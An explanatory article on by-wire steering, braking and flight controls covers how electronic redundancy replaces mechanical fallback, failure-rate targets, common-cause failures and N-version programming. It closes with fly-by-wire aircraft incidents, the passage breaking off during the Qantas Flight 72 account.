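# By-wire controls and the loss of mechanical fallback in vehicles and machines

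## What a mechanical fallback is

A mechanical fallback is a shaft, cable or hydraulic line that lets a person work a control with their own force after the electronics or power supply have failed. Cars have traditionally had one for steering and another for braking. The driver's hands turn a shaft that leads to the front wheels, and the driver's foot pushes fluid to the brakes. In older aircraft, cables and rods carried the pilot's force from the stick to the control surfaces.

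By-wire control removes that path or keeps it only as a backup. Sensors measure what the person does with the wheel, pedal or stick. A computer turns the measurements into a command and sends it as an electrical signal to an actuator, which is the motor, valve or cylinder that moves the part. In aviation this is called fly-by-wire. In cars, *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (2020) lists three functions that commonly switch to electronic control: throttle, braking and steering.

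### One steering command and one braking command

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns a shaft, the steering column, that runs down towards the front axle. At the bottom, a small gear called the pinion meshes with a toothed bar called the rack and slides it left or right. Rods at the ends of the rack turn the front wheels. Most modern cars add an electric motor that senses how hard the driver is twisting the shaft and pushes in the same direction. If the motor fails, the driver can still steer through the shaft, but turning the wheel takes more effort.

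The law limits how heavy a car's steering may be. The United Nations' original steering rule, *Regulation No. 79* (1988), allowed a car in working order to require up to 15 decanewtons of force at the rim of the steering wheel (roughly the weight of 15 kilograms) to enter a turn of 12 metres' radius at 10 km/h. After a failure, it allowed up to 30 decanewtons for a gentler turn of 20 metres' radius. It also let the extra heaviness serve as the driver's warning that something had broken.

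The brake pedal pushes a piston that pressurizes fluid in pipes to each wheel, where other pistons squeeze pads against a disc. A booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot. Without it the brakes still work, though more weakly, because the fluid carries force from the pedal to the pads. The eCFR, the online edition of the United States' federal regulations, defines a hydraulic brake system as one that uses fluid "as a medium for transmitting force" from the control to the brake.

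In a steer-by-wire car the shaft is missing or disconnected. In 2018 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, described how a generic system works. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel and the torque from the driver's hands. A control module uses these readings to calculate the angle for the front wheels, then drives a steering motor that moves the rack. The motor sends its position back to the module so the module can keep correcting the angle. Another motor, at the steering wheel, pushes against the driver's hands, because without a shaft nothing else resists them. Software generates all of this "road feel", so its designers can leave out small bumps. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026) calls the assembly at the driver's end the "hand wheel actuator" and the one at the rack the "road wheel actuator".

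Brakes can also be built without a mechanical fallback. The car news site InsideEVs describes a "dry" brake-by-wire system from the German supplier ZF, which uses no brake fluid and sends the pedal's signal only electrically to a motor at each wheel. InsideEVs describes the pedal in a similar Brembo design as an input device. Other by-wire brakes keep their fluid and a hydraulic push-through, a passage through which the driver's foot can still press fluid to the brakes if the electronics fail.

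A later version of the UN rule, UN/ECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008), separates the "control transmission", which carries signals, from the "energy transmission", which carries the power to move the wheels. A steering column does both with one piece of steel, and the driver's arms can supply the energy. In a by-wire car, the signal wires do not carry the force that turns the wheels, so the car needs an energy source and a store, such as a battery. If the battery dies, the driver of an ordinary car loses power assistance, but the driver of a by-wire car with no backup shaft and no second supply loses steering altogether.

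### Fallback and physical override

A mechanical link lets a person keep operating the machine after a failure, which is what "fallback" means. It also gives them a physical override that software cannot block.

The difference shows in two steering faults that ISO lists: "loss of steerability", in which the driver turns the wheel and the car does not respond, and "self-steering", in which the road wheels move without a command. Both carry ASIL D, the most demanding safety rating in the car industry's standard for electronic faults. A steering shaft helps with loss of steerability because the driver can still turn the wheels by muscle, and with self-steering because the driver's hands stay connected to the wheels even if the computer has not detected the fault.

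A car can steer itself even when no part is broken. The control module in NHTSA's generic system receives steering requests from the driver and from other vehicle systems, such as automated lane centering, and arbitrates between them. It can also steer independently of the driver. NHTSA's analysts listed bad arbitration between conflicting requests as one way a car could move sideways unintentionally.

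Some designs provide a fallback but no physical override. NHTSA calls a steer-by-wire car "intermediate" if it keeps a steering column as a backup and uses a clutch to connect it to the rack when the electronics fail. In NHTSA's analysis, the control module issues the command to engage that backup. As long as the module detects no fault, the clutch stays open, and a driver who wants to override the computer cannot use the column to do so. By contrast, a switch that physically cuts power to a factory robot provides an override but no fallback. Software cannot block the switch, but no one can keep operating the robot after using it.

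Spare electronics can therefore replace the mechanical fallback but not the physical override, because each spare channel, like the main one, must accept the person's input before anything moves.

Physical override also has limits. In an ordinary car the assist motor acts on the same mechanism as the driver, so a motor strong enough to help park a heavy car can also push against the driver's arms. The driver still feels that push, and the driver's force still reaches the wheels. Steer-by-wire can remove the feeling as well. Nexteer's *Steer-by-Wire*, a supplier's product page, presents this as a benefit, describing an automatic emergency swerve as "seamless to the driver" and stating that the steering wheel can stay still while the car steers itself.

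### Four levels of human authority

What a person on board can do to the machine falls into four levels.

| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mechanical control | Move the wheels or brakes by muscle, whatever the software does | A car with a steering column and hydraulic brakes |
| Electronic override | Give a command that the software should obey, as long as the software and its power supply work | A steer-by-wire car with no backup shaft |
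| Stop or pull-over request only | Ask the vehicle to halt, without being able to steer it | A passenger pressing the pull-over button in a driverless taxi |
| No control on board | Nothing | A delivery vehicle that carries parcels and no people |

Passengers in a car with no steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab, can at most request a stop. A vehicle can also have different levels of fallback for different functions. For example, it can steer by wire but keep a hydraulic push-through for the brakes.

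These levels are separate from the better-known SAE levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving the car does. A car can drive itself and still have a steering column. The two scales become related at SAE Level 4, where the car handles all the driving under set conditions and its designers can no longer count on a driver to step in after a fault.

Legal wording can blur the line between direct mechanical control and electronic override. According to UN/ECE, a driver can at all times override a steering-assistance function "by deliberate action". If a shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, the driver can do this by force, but without a shaft the override works only if the software allows it.

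### Terms for steering power and for failure

UN/ECE rules classify steering by where the force comes from. In power-assisted steering it comes from both the driver's muscles and an energy supply, while in full-power steering it comes from the energy supply alone. The rules also count steering as power-assisted if a motor or pump normally does all the work but the driver's muscles can take over after a fault. On that wording, a steer-by-wire car with a usable backup column is power-assisted, and one without a column is full-power. If a mechanical part only indicates position and is too weak to carry the steering forces, the rules disregard it and treat the transmission as purely electric or hydraulic.

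Engineers have a second set of terms for what a system does after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that car engineers used these terms inconsistently, and proposed exact definitions. For a given combination of faults *f*, they assign the system an operability *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is safe and still doing its job
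- *o(f)* = 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise

A system with *o(f)* = 0 is fail-safe. One with *o(f)* = 1 is fail-operational if it still delivers its nominal performance, and fail-degraded if it delivers less. Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps working after a fault.

Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering rack with two motors, A and B. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so motor A has failed safe. Whether the car is safe depends on motor B. Suppose the steering needs up to 100 units of torque. If B can supply all 100 alone, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 60, and 60 is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, the same shutdown would leave a moving car with no steering. They add that each label holds only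 for particular faults, and that a single uncovered combination of faults invalidates a claim about the whole system.

This is why switching off, the usual remedy for a faulty machine, does not work for steering. Under ISO's standard, a car that has lost redundancy or steering performance reaches its safe state when it has slowed to 10 km/h or less with a warning to the driver, so the steering has to keep working until then.

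### Chronology

- 1972: NASA flies a converted F-8 fighter with digital electronic controls and no mechanical backup.
- 1988: The Airbus A320, a fly-by-wire airliner, enters service. In December the first UN Regulation 79 takes effect; its scope leaves out main steering systems with a purely hydraulic or electric transmission.
- 2000: *A System-Safety Process For By-Wire Automotive Systems* (2000) sets out a method for analysing the hazards of steer-by-wire.
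- 2005: By April, a revised Regulation 79 admits steering with no mechanical link.
- 2013: The first series-production steer-by-wire car appears, by the account in Automotive IQ's *What Is Steer-by-Wire?*
- 2018: NHTSA counts one production model with steer-by-wire.
- 2023: Tesla delivers its first Cybertrucks, which have no backup steering shaft.
- May 2026: ISO publishes its steer-by-wire safety standard.
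- July 2026: A Chinese standard that permits steering without mechanical backup takes effect, according to Automotive IQ.
- October 2026: Mercedes-Benz is taking orders for a steer-by-wire saloon, as Autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026) reports.
- November 2026: BYD's Fang Cheng Bao brand presents a production car whose steering wheel retracts into the dashboard, described by Kardoudi (2026), in *BYD just killed the steering wheel as we know it*.

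### Why makers remove the link, and the objection

Nearly every maker gives space as a reason for by-wire controls. Bosch advertises the freedom to redesign the interior. Mercedes-Benz says in *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) that a flatter steering wheel opens up the cabin and makes it easier to get in and out. The retracting wheel that Kardoudi describes takes ten seconds to fold away and frees about 25 centimetres in front of the driver. Factories also benefit because one design can serve both left-hand and right-hand drive.

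Nexteer also lists lower weight as a benefit but gives no figure. Any saving is smaller if the maker keeps a column and clutch as a backup, because the car then carries both systems. Buyers have not saved money so far either. Autorevue reports that the Mercedes system is a 3,000-euro option in Austria, a price that includes rear-wheel steering.

Another attraction is a variable steering ratio, which means that software can change how far the road wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. It can make the steering quick in a car park and less sensitive on a motorway. In the Mercedes, turning the steering wheel 170 degrees, less than half a turn, moves the road wheels from full left to full right. Consumer Reports warned that such setups can take some getting used to and was glad that Mercedes still sells the car with conventional steering.

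Steer-by-wire allows the removal of the rigid steering column, which can injure the driver in a frontal crash. UN/ECE gave the column's removal as one reason for changing the rules. Steer-by-wire may also prevent some crashes. When a car brakes with two wheels on ice and two on dry road, it pulls to one side, and an electronic system can counter-steer immediately. Dominic Neumann of Bosch told Automotive IQ that this makes it possible to "remove the driver from the loop". Doing so also removes the driver's ability to physically override the system.

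Makers also present steer-by-wire as preparation for automated driving. Automation needs an actuator that responds to electrical commands, but the steering assist motor in an ordinary car already does that, and driverless taxis have carried passengers for years in cars that kept their steering columns. Removing the column lets designers keep the steering wheel still as the car turns, fold it away or leave it out.

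The basic objection to by-wire controls is that if the electronics fail, there is no mechanical backup. Manufacturers respond by adding redundancy. Mercedes-Benz, for example, uses two signal paths and, if both fail, steers with the rear axle and by braking individual wheels. All of these measures are electronic. Makers of by-wire systems also have to demonstrate reliability that makers of steering columns could assume, because UN rules long treated the mechanical parts of a steering system as not liable to fail.

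Experience on the road cannot settle the matter yet because, as ISO notes, there has been no widespread use in mass-market cars. ISO also notes that drivers who lose steering tend to turn the wheel further instead of braking at once, which makes the driver a poor final safeguard. Mercedes-Benz reports more than a million test kilometres, or about 20,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h. The usual hardware target for an ASIL D function is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Testing on Mercedes-Benz's scale can expose design mistakes, but it cannot confirm such a low failure rate. Even a system that never failed would answer only the part of the objection that concerns fallback, because working software can still reject or override the driver's input.

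## How duplicated electronics replace a mechanical part

A steering system with no shaft has to detect a fault, isolate the faulty part and keep working with the rest before the car leaves its lane. The sensors, computers, motor, power supply and data lines that link the driver's hands to the road wheels therefore all need spares. The safety these spares add depends on how often they fail at the same time as the parts they back up.

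### Finding the faulty part

If the driver turns the steering wheel to 10 degrees and the only sensor reads 40, the computer cannot detect the error. With two sensors, it can detect that one is faulty but cannot identify which. With three, it can use the two readings that agree.

Computers can vote in the same way. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System With Active Steering* (Becker, Brewer et al., 2018), a study for NHTSA, describes a "triplex" layout with three controllers. If one controller disagrees with the other two, the system presumes it is faulty and blocks it from steering. A "dual-dual" layout has two pairs of controllers. If the controllers in one pair disagree, that whole pair drops out and the other pair steers, so the system does not have to identify which controller was wrong.

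Some checks need no duplicate part. A sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to check whether the message changed on the way. Software can also check whether related readings agree, such as the angle of the road wheels and the rate at which the car is turning. A checksum cannot get a message through a broken cable, so the system also needs a second data line, preferably on a different route through the car.

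The motor is harder to duplicate because any spare has to move the same rack. Designers can fit two motors, or they can split the copper windings of one motor into two sets, each with its own power electronics and supply. If one set fails, the other still turns the motor with about half the torque, which leaves the steering fail-degraded if that is enough to drive safely. The two sets still share a rotor, bearings and gears, so a mechanical jam stops both. Two complete motors share fewer parts, but one that seizes could still lock the rack. Becker and colleagues therefore call for a design in which a failed motor, even a jammed one, cannot stop the other from steering.

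Production systems use similar layouts. According to EDI Weekly's *The X-By-Wire Era Begins*, a trade-press report, Nexteer's system has two controllers, two power supplies and several communication and actuation paths, and its backup paths take over within milliseconds. Two controllers are enough only if each can detect its own faults, because if they disagree, there is no third controller to outvote the faulty one.

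The changeover has to be fast because a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres in a tenth of a second. It must finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it creates a hazard. Becker and colleagues give no single value for this interval and leave designers to set it from data, analysis or engineering judgment. In *Functional Safety Concept Design of Vehicle Steer-by-Wire System*, Li, Kaku and colleagues (2024) set theirs straight after the hazard analysis and then derived the detailed requirements.

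### Reduced-performance modes

After a fault, the car has less protection against the next one. Becker and colleagues propose that a car with no backup shaft move through a series of safe states, with tighter restrictions as spares run out.

| What has failed | What the car does | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| One of three redundant elements | Steers normally | Amber light |
| Two elements | Restricts propulsion and allows only a limited number of further starts | Red light |
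| All redundant elements | Slows gradually to a stop, perhaps steering a little by braking individual wheels | Red light |
| The motor that provides road feel | Switches that motor off; the driver can still steer | Amber light |
| Rear-wheel steering, if fitted | Returns the rear wheels to straight ahead | Amber light |

If a first fault leaves too little steering torque, the car skips a stage and goes directly to restricted propulsion. After a second fault in the same set of spares, it may continue in that mode only if a live self-test can identify the faulty part. Otherwise it has to stop, because a vote between two disagreeing channels has no majority. The car also has to stop after a second fault in the power supply.

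Designers do not have to duplicate everything to make a car fail-operational. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that the amount of redundancy should depend on what the vehicle must still do after a fault. A driverless car that only has to pull over needs less surviving hardware than one that has to finish its trip. In their computer model of a hypothetical vehicle, the best design that still met the safety conditions cut lifetime costs by 5.55%. Moving or combining functions gave more safe options than simply removing parts, which achieved little.

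### Loss of the low-voltage supply

An electric car has a large battery at several hundred volts, but its steering electronics usually run on a separate low-voltage network, traditionally 12 volts. A converter feeds this network from the large battery, and if the converter fails, a small battery can supply the steering for a while. But if a cable shorts to the car's body, the network's voltage can collapse at once, and two controllers on the same network both lose power.

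Designers usually divide the power network in two, give each half its own energy store and put a fast switch between them. When one half short-circuits, the switch opens and the other half keeps its voltage. Becker and colleagues want low-voltage power to last until the car has reached a safe state, so the working half has to store enough energy to steer while the car slows down. UN rules include a test of this reserve.

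A backup battery can also deteriorate unnoticed. An old one may show a normal voltage while the car is parked but fail when the steering motor draws a heavy current, so the car has to test the battery under load.

### The failure-rate targets

ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings, grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The usual ASIL D target, fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, covers only random hardware faults. At exactly that rate, a million cars each driven for 300 hours a year would have about three such failures a year in total.

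Aviation's limit for each catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each. Because the 100 is an assumption, the result is a design limit rather than a measured accident rate.

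The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines the rate as an average in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current guidance on aircraft system safety. The rate is the number of times engineers expect the failure to occur over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. The two targets cover different hazards, so they do not show that aircraft controls are ten times safer than car steering. A car that loses its steering may still stop without hitting anything.

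Aviation also has a rule that does not depend on probability. An earlier version of the guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), told designers to assume that any single element could fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft could still fly on and land safely. The current version counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so two computers that fail from the same cause do not count as separate safeguards.

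### When both channels fail for the same reason

Take two steering channels, either of which can steer the car alone, and suppose that each fails once in 100,000 hours on average. That is a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a hundred times better than the ASIL D target and ten times better than the aviation figure.

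Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared housing. Engineers call this fraction β (beta) and the failure rate of one channel λ (lambda). Over one hour, the probability of losing both channels is approximately

((1 − β)λ)² + βλ

The independent part is still about 10⁻¹⁰, but the shared part is 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The shared part is about 2,000 times larger, so the total is also about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one double failure in 5 million hours. The system misses the ASIL D target by a factor of 20 and the aviation figure by a factor of 200.

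A third channel of the same kind would barely help if the water reached it too. To meet the ASIL D target, the designers would have to cut the shared fraction to just under 0.1%, or keep it at 2% and make each channel about 20 times more reliable. Shared failures are too rare to count in ordinary tests, so engineers usually estimate the fraction from checklists and experience. A small error in that estimate matters far more than a small error in the independent part.

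The calculation also assumes that the car detects the first failure within the hour. If a standby channel can fail silently and the car tests it only every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed at a random moment is about 0.5%. The working channel still fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the car loses its steering at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, five times the ASIL D target, even without a shared cause. Becker and colleagues therefore want the system to check itself regularly, for example each time the driver starts or switches off the car. ISO 26262 also has separate measures for faults that can cause harm on their own and for those that stay hidden.

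Becker and colleagues require an analysis of common causes of failure at ASIL D. Their list of environmental hazards includes heat, moisture, corrosion and electromagnetic interference, any of which could affect several channels at once. Designers can put the channels in separate housings, run their cables along different routes and use different components, as Boeing did with the processors in the 777's flight computers. These measures do not protect against the same programming mistake in every channel.

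### Why the targets leave out software errors

Hardware parts wear out or break at different times, so engineers can count the failures and calculate a rate. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first day in every copy. When an input triggers that mistake, three identical computers all make the same error, so voting among them cannot catch it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws the same distinction, stating that redundancy makes hardware much more reliable because parts wear out independently, but that this does not automatically hold for software.

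The standards therefore deal with design errors through the development process. The FAA distinguishes an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or a program, from the failure it may cause. It relies on "development assurance", planned work to find and correct errors until there is enough confidence that the system meets its safety objectives. ISO 26262 also prescribes methods for specifying, writing and testing software. These methods make mistakes less likely, but they do not provide a number to add to the hardware failure rate.

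A manufacturer also cannot establish such a low failure rate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level, even for software designed to tolerate faults. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take more than 340,000 years on one test rig, or more than 340 years on a thousand. Any change to the software could also introduce a new mistake and undermine the earlier results.

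Engineers can avoid such long tests by measuring the parts separately and multiplying the results, but only if the parts fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes BMW's methods, gives a simplified example. A car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the radar misses one and the laser scanner misses two. Allowing for the small sample and assuming independence, Werling and colleagues calculate that the combined system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the whole system directly would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate.

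But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three sensors, the true miss rate is about ten times the calculated one, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such pedestrian. Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently for a first analysis, then examine how the failures depend on each other.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

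N-version programming is one proposed remedy for software errors. Several teams write different programs for the same task, and the system chooses among their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without communicating. Each program used radar points to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

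In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs to estimate how often they will fail together, though the result does not show that a vote between them is useless.

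*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce up to 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

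Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared mistakes. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

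Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million cases, and the average group of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice even without independence, as the researcher Les Hatton had argued earlier. But the averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very poor program produced 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. When two members of a group shared the common mistake, they outvoted the correct program.

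*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on a wider range of tasks. The study tested programs by 12 AI models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, this share was below 30%. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

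These experiments used small, self-contained programs, so their percentages do not apply to steering software. The experiments still support using dissimilar designs as an extra defence, as long as nobody claims the reliability that fully independent failures would give. A shared specification is a particular weakness, because separate teams can all correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

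A simple limiter can sometimes do more than another complex program. In a lane-keeping example from Werling and colleagues, a violent steering command could be uncontrollable even for a driver with both hands firmly on the wheel. A limiter that caps the steering force can prevent this without analyzing the road, and engineers can build it to ASIL D. The driver can probably correct the smaller errors that remain. Monitors for AI controllers use a similar idea, but such limits are not enough when no driver is ready to correct the remaining errors.

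### What ISO 19725:2026 requires

The first international safety standard for steer-by-wire, from ISO, requires a car to keep its steering, or at least the driver's control over its direction, after an electrical fault in the steering system, the power supply or the vehicle's communications. The system must isolate faulty parts and keep the remaining channels working until the car reaches a safe state. After a first fault, the car must still be able to stay in its lane.

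The standard covers self-steering, loss of steerability, and three faults the driver would notice at the steering wheel: the wheel loses its resistance, locks, or no longer matches the angle of the road wheels. ISO allows friction or damping to replace the active road feel if the motor at the steering wheel fails. It also recognizes that the brakes and powertrain can help change the car's direction. The rules for degraded operation include automatic speed reduction, limits on how long the car may stay in use, and conditions for returning to normal after a fault clears.

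ISO describes these requirements as "necessary but not sufficient". A manufacturer still has to apply ISO 26262 in full and carry out a complete hazard analysis of its own design. The standard covers only manual driving, with the driver holding the wheel, in passenger cars and light commercial vehicles. It does not cover misuse by drivers who let go. It also sets no requirements for automated steering, so a car could meet the standard and still have an automated driving function whose steering commands it does not cover. Manufacturers with a different layout have to determine for themselves whether the requirements fit it.

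### A shaft compared with its electronic substitute

A steering shaft can break, bend, seize or work loose at a joint. A mechanic can look for cracks and wear, and the driver may feel play or hear a noise before anything breaks. The electronic substitute can fail in many more ways, through a wrong reading, a late message, a flat battery, a short circuit or a programming mistake, and a mechanic cannot see most of these. Becker and colleagues' list of safety requirements for steer-by-wire reflects this difference. Only two of the 81 requirements concern the mechanical backup itself: the system should check that the backup is available, and using it should take no more effort than steering an ordinary car without power assistance.

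Electronics can test themselves every time the car starts and while it is moving. When they find a fault, they can warn the driver, limit the speed, and record when the fault appeared and how long the car took to reach a safe state. A mechanical shaft cannot detect a growing crack, so if no one inspects it, the first clear sign may be the break. But self-tests only find the kinds of fault that engineers thought to test for, and a computer that correctly carries out a mistaken requirement reports no fault.

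By-wire steering also keeps some of the old mechanical risks, because a rack and rods still have to turn the wheels, but it loses the steel shaft as a backup. Water, a dead battery or a software error that disables two computers would leave a shaft intact, so the shaft shares very few causes of failure with the electronics.

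## Fly-by-wire aircraft and their failures

Airliners lost their mechanical controls gradually, and they have the longest record of any machines that depend on electronics to carry out a person's commands. The controls move several surfaces. Elevators and a horizontal stabilizer at the tail raise or lower the nose, ailerons and spoilers on the wings bank the aircraft, and a rudder on the fin swings the nose left or right.

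### How the mechanical path shrank

NASA's F-8, which first flew with digital controls in May 1972, used a computer from the Apollo moon programme. Engineers had removed the cables and rods between the stick and the control surfaces. The aircraft had only one digital computer, so it also carried a separate three-channel analogue backup that could move all the main control surfaces. The backup was electronic too, and if both systems failed, the pilot could only eject.

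Airbus was more cautious with the A320 in 1988 and kept two mechanical links, one from the pedals to the rudder and one from a cockpit trim wheel to the stabilizer. If every flight-control computer fails, the crew can raise or lower the nose with the trim wheel and turn with the pedals, because swinging the nose sideways also banks the aircraft. They cannot move the elevators, ailerons or spoilers. Airbus intended this backup to keep the aircraft level while the crew restarts the computers.

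The pilots work valves, and hydraulic pressure moves the stabilizer and the rudder. The backup therefore works after a computer failure but not after a hydraulic failure. The trim wheel also gives the crew a physical override, because its mechanical input takes priority over the computers' commands to the stabilizer.

During landing practice at Tallinn in February 2018, the computers of a SmartLynx A320 lost control of both elevators as the aircraft touched the runway and took off again. The nose rose steeply and then dropped, and the crew regained control with the trim wheel and engine thrust. Everyone survived the landing that followed, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

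Later designs moved the backup into electronics.

| Aircraft and first year | What the crew can still move after all flight-control computers fail | What that path still needs |
|---|---|---|
| F-8 test aircraft, 1972 | The main control surfaces, through the analogue backup | Electricity and hydraulics |
| Airbus A320, 1988 | The stabilizer, by trim wheel, and the rudder, by pedals | Hydraulics |
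| Boeing 777, 1995 | All the main surfaces, through simpler electronics. If those fail too, the stabilizer and one pair of spoilers, by cable | Hydraulics, and electricity for everything except the cables |
| Airbus A380, 2007, and A350, 2015 | Some ailerons and elevators, the rudder and the stabilizer, through a separate electronic backup | Electricity, with hydraulic or electric actuators |
| Boeing 787, 2011 | All the main surfaces, as in the 777. If that path fails too, the stabilizer and a pair of spoilers, by separate wiring | Electricity, and hydraulics for most surfaces |

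In the A380, A350 and 787, no cable or rod leads from the cockpit to the control surfaces. But some actuators in the A380 and A350 have their own electric pump, so the crew can still move several surfaces after losing all hydraulic pressure. In an A320, the same loss would leave the crew unable to move any control surface.

### The 777's three computers

The 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing one processor from Intel, one from Motorola and one from AMD. Within a computer, one processor issues commands and the other two check it. A flaw in one make of chip would therefore affect only one processor in each computer, and the other two could detect it.

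The software is less varied than the hardware. Boeing settled on a single program and translated it into machine code with three different compilers, one for each type of chip. This protects against compiler errors, but an error in the program or its requirements would be present in all nine processors.

Boeing provides a simpler electronic fallback that bypasses the three primary computers. Four other electronic units sit between the cockpit and the actuators, and in "direct mode" they turn the pilots' movements into surface movements without the primary computers. The system changes to direct mode automatically if all three computers fail. Pilots can also select it with a cockpit switch, which lets them bypass the complex software while keeping control of every main surface.

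### How Airbus control laws degrade

A control law is the set of rules by which software turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In the A320's normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, meaning how hard the aircraft presses its occupants into their seats, and the computers work out how far to move the elevators. The software also enforces limits, called protections, that stop the aircraft from exceeding 2.5 g, banking beyond 67 degrees or raising its nose more than 30 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. Other protections prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and act against excessive speed.

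A single computer failure normally changes none of this, because another computer takes over. After further failures, the aircraft steps down through simpler laws.

| Law | Typical trigger on an A320 | What the stick does | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No fault, or one computer failed | Commands load factor and rate of roll | All |
| Alternate | Loss of two of the three air-data sources, or of both elevator and aileron computers | Commands load factor, but moves the roll surfaces directly | The load limit stays. The pitch and bank limits disappear. Stall and overspeed protection weaken or disappear |
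| Direct | Lowering the landing gear in alternate law, or loss of all three inertial references | Moves the surfaces in proportion | None, and the crew must trim by hand |
| Mechanical backup | Loss of all flight-control computers or all electrical power | Nothing | None |

Another control law applies when the aircraft is already far outside its limits. A crew manual quoted in *Airbus crash/training flight*, a pilots' forum thread, lists the thresholds, which include a bank of more than 125 degrees and a speed below 60 knots. Beyond them, the load limit is the only protection that remains, and automatic trim stops, so that the software does not counteract the pilots' attempt to recover.

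These steps keep the aircraft controllable, but they remove protections when something has already gone wrong. On Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, blocked airspeed probes produced unreliable readings. Lacagnina recounts in *Sustained Stall* that the electronics reacted as designed by rejecting the data, disconnecting the autopilot and dropping to a lower law. The startled pilot pulled the nose up steeply, and without automatic stall protection the aircraft stalled. The same stick movement would probably not have stalled it in normal law. After the electronics correctly rejected the data, the outcome depended on the crew, who did not run the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

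Sensors can also fail without the computers detecting it. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, while its crew was testing its behaviour at low speed, and all seven people on board died. Water had frozen in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. The two stuck at similar readings, and the stall protection that the crew was waiting for did not activate.

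### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how one of the aircraft's three air-data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. The autopilot disconnected and warnings appeared, most of them false. Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly.

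The flight-control computers had received a false reading of a very high angle of attack and lowered the nose to prevent a stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down and descended 650 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, the aircraft responded about two seconds after the pilot pulled back on the stick. A second, less severe dive followed within three minutes.

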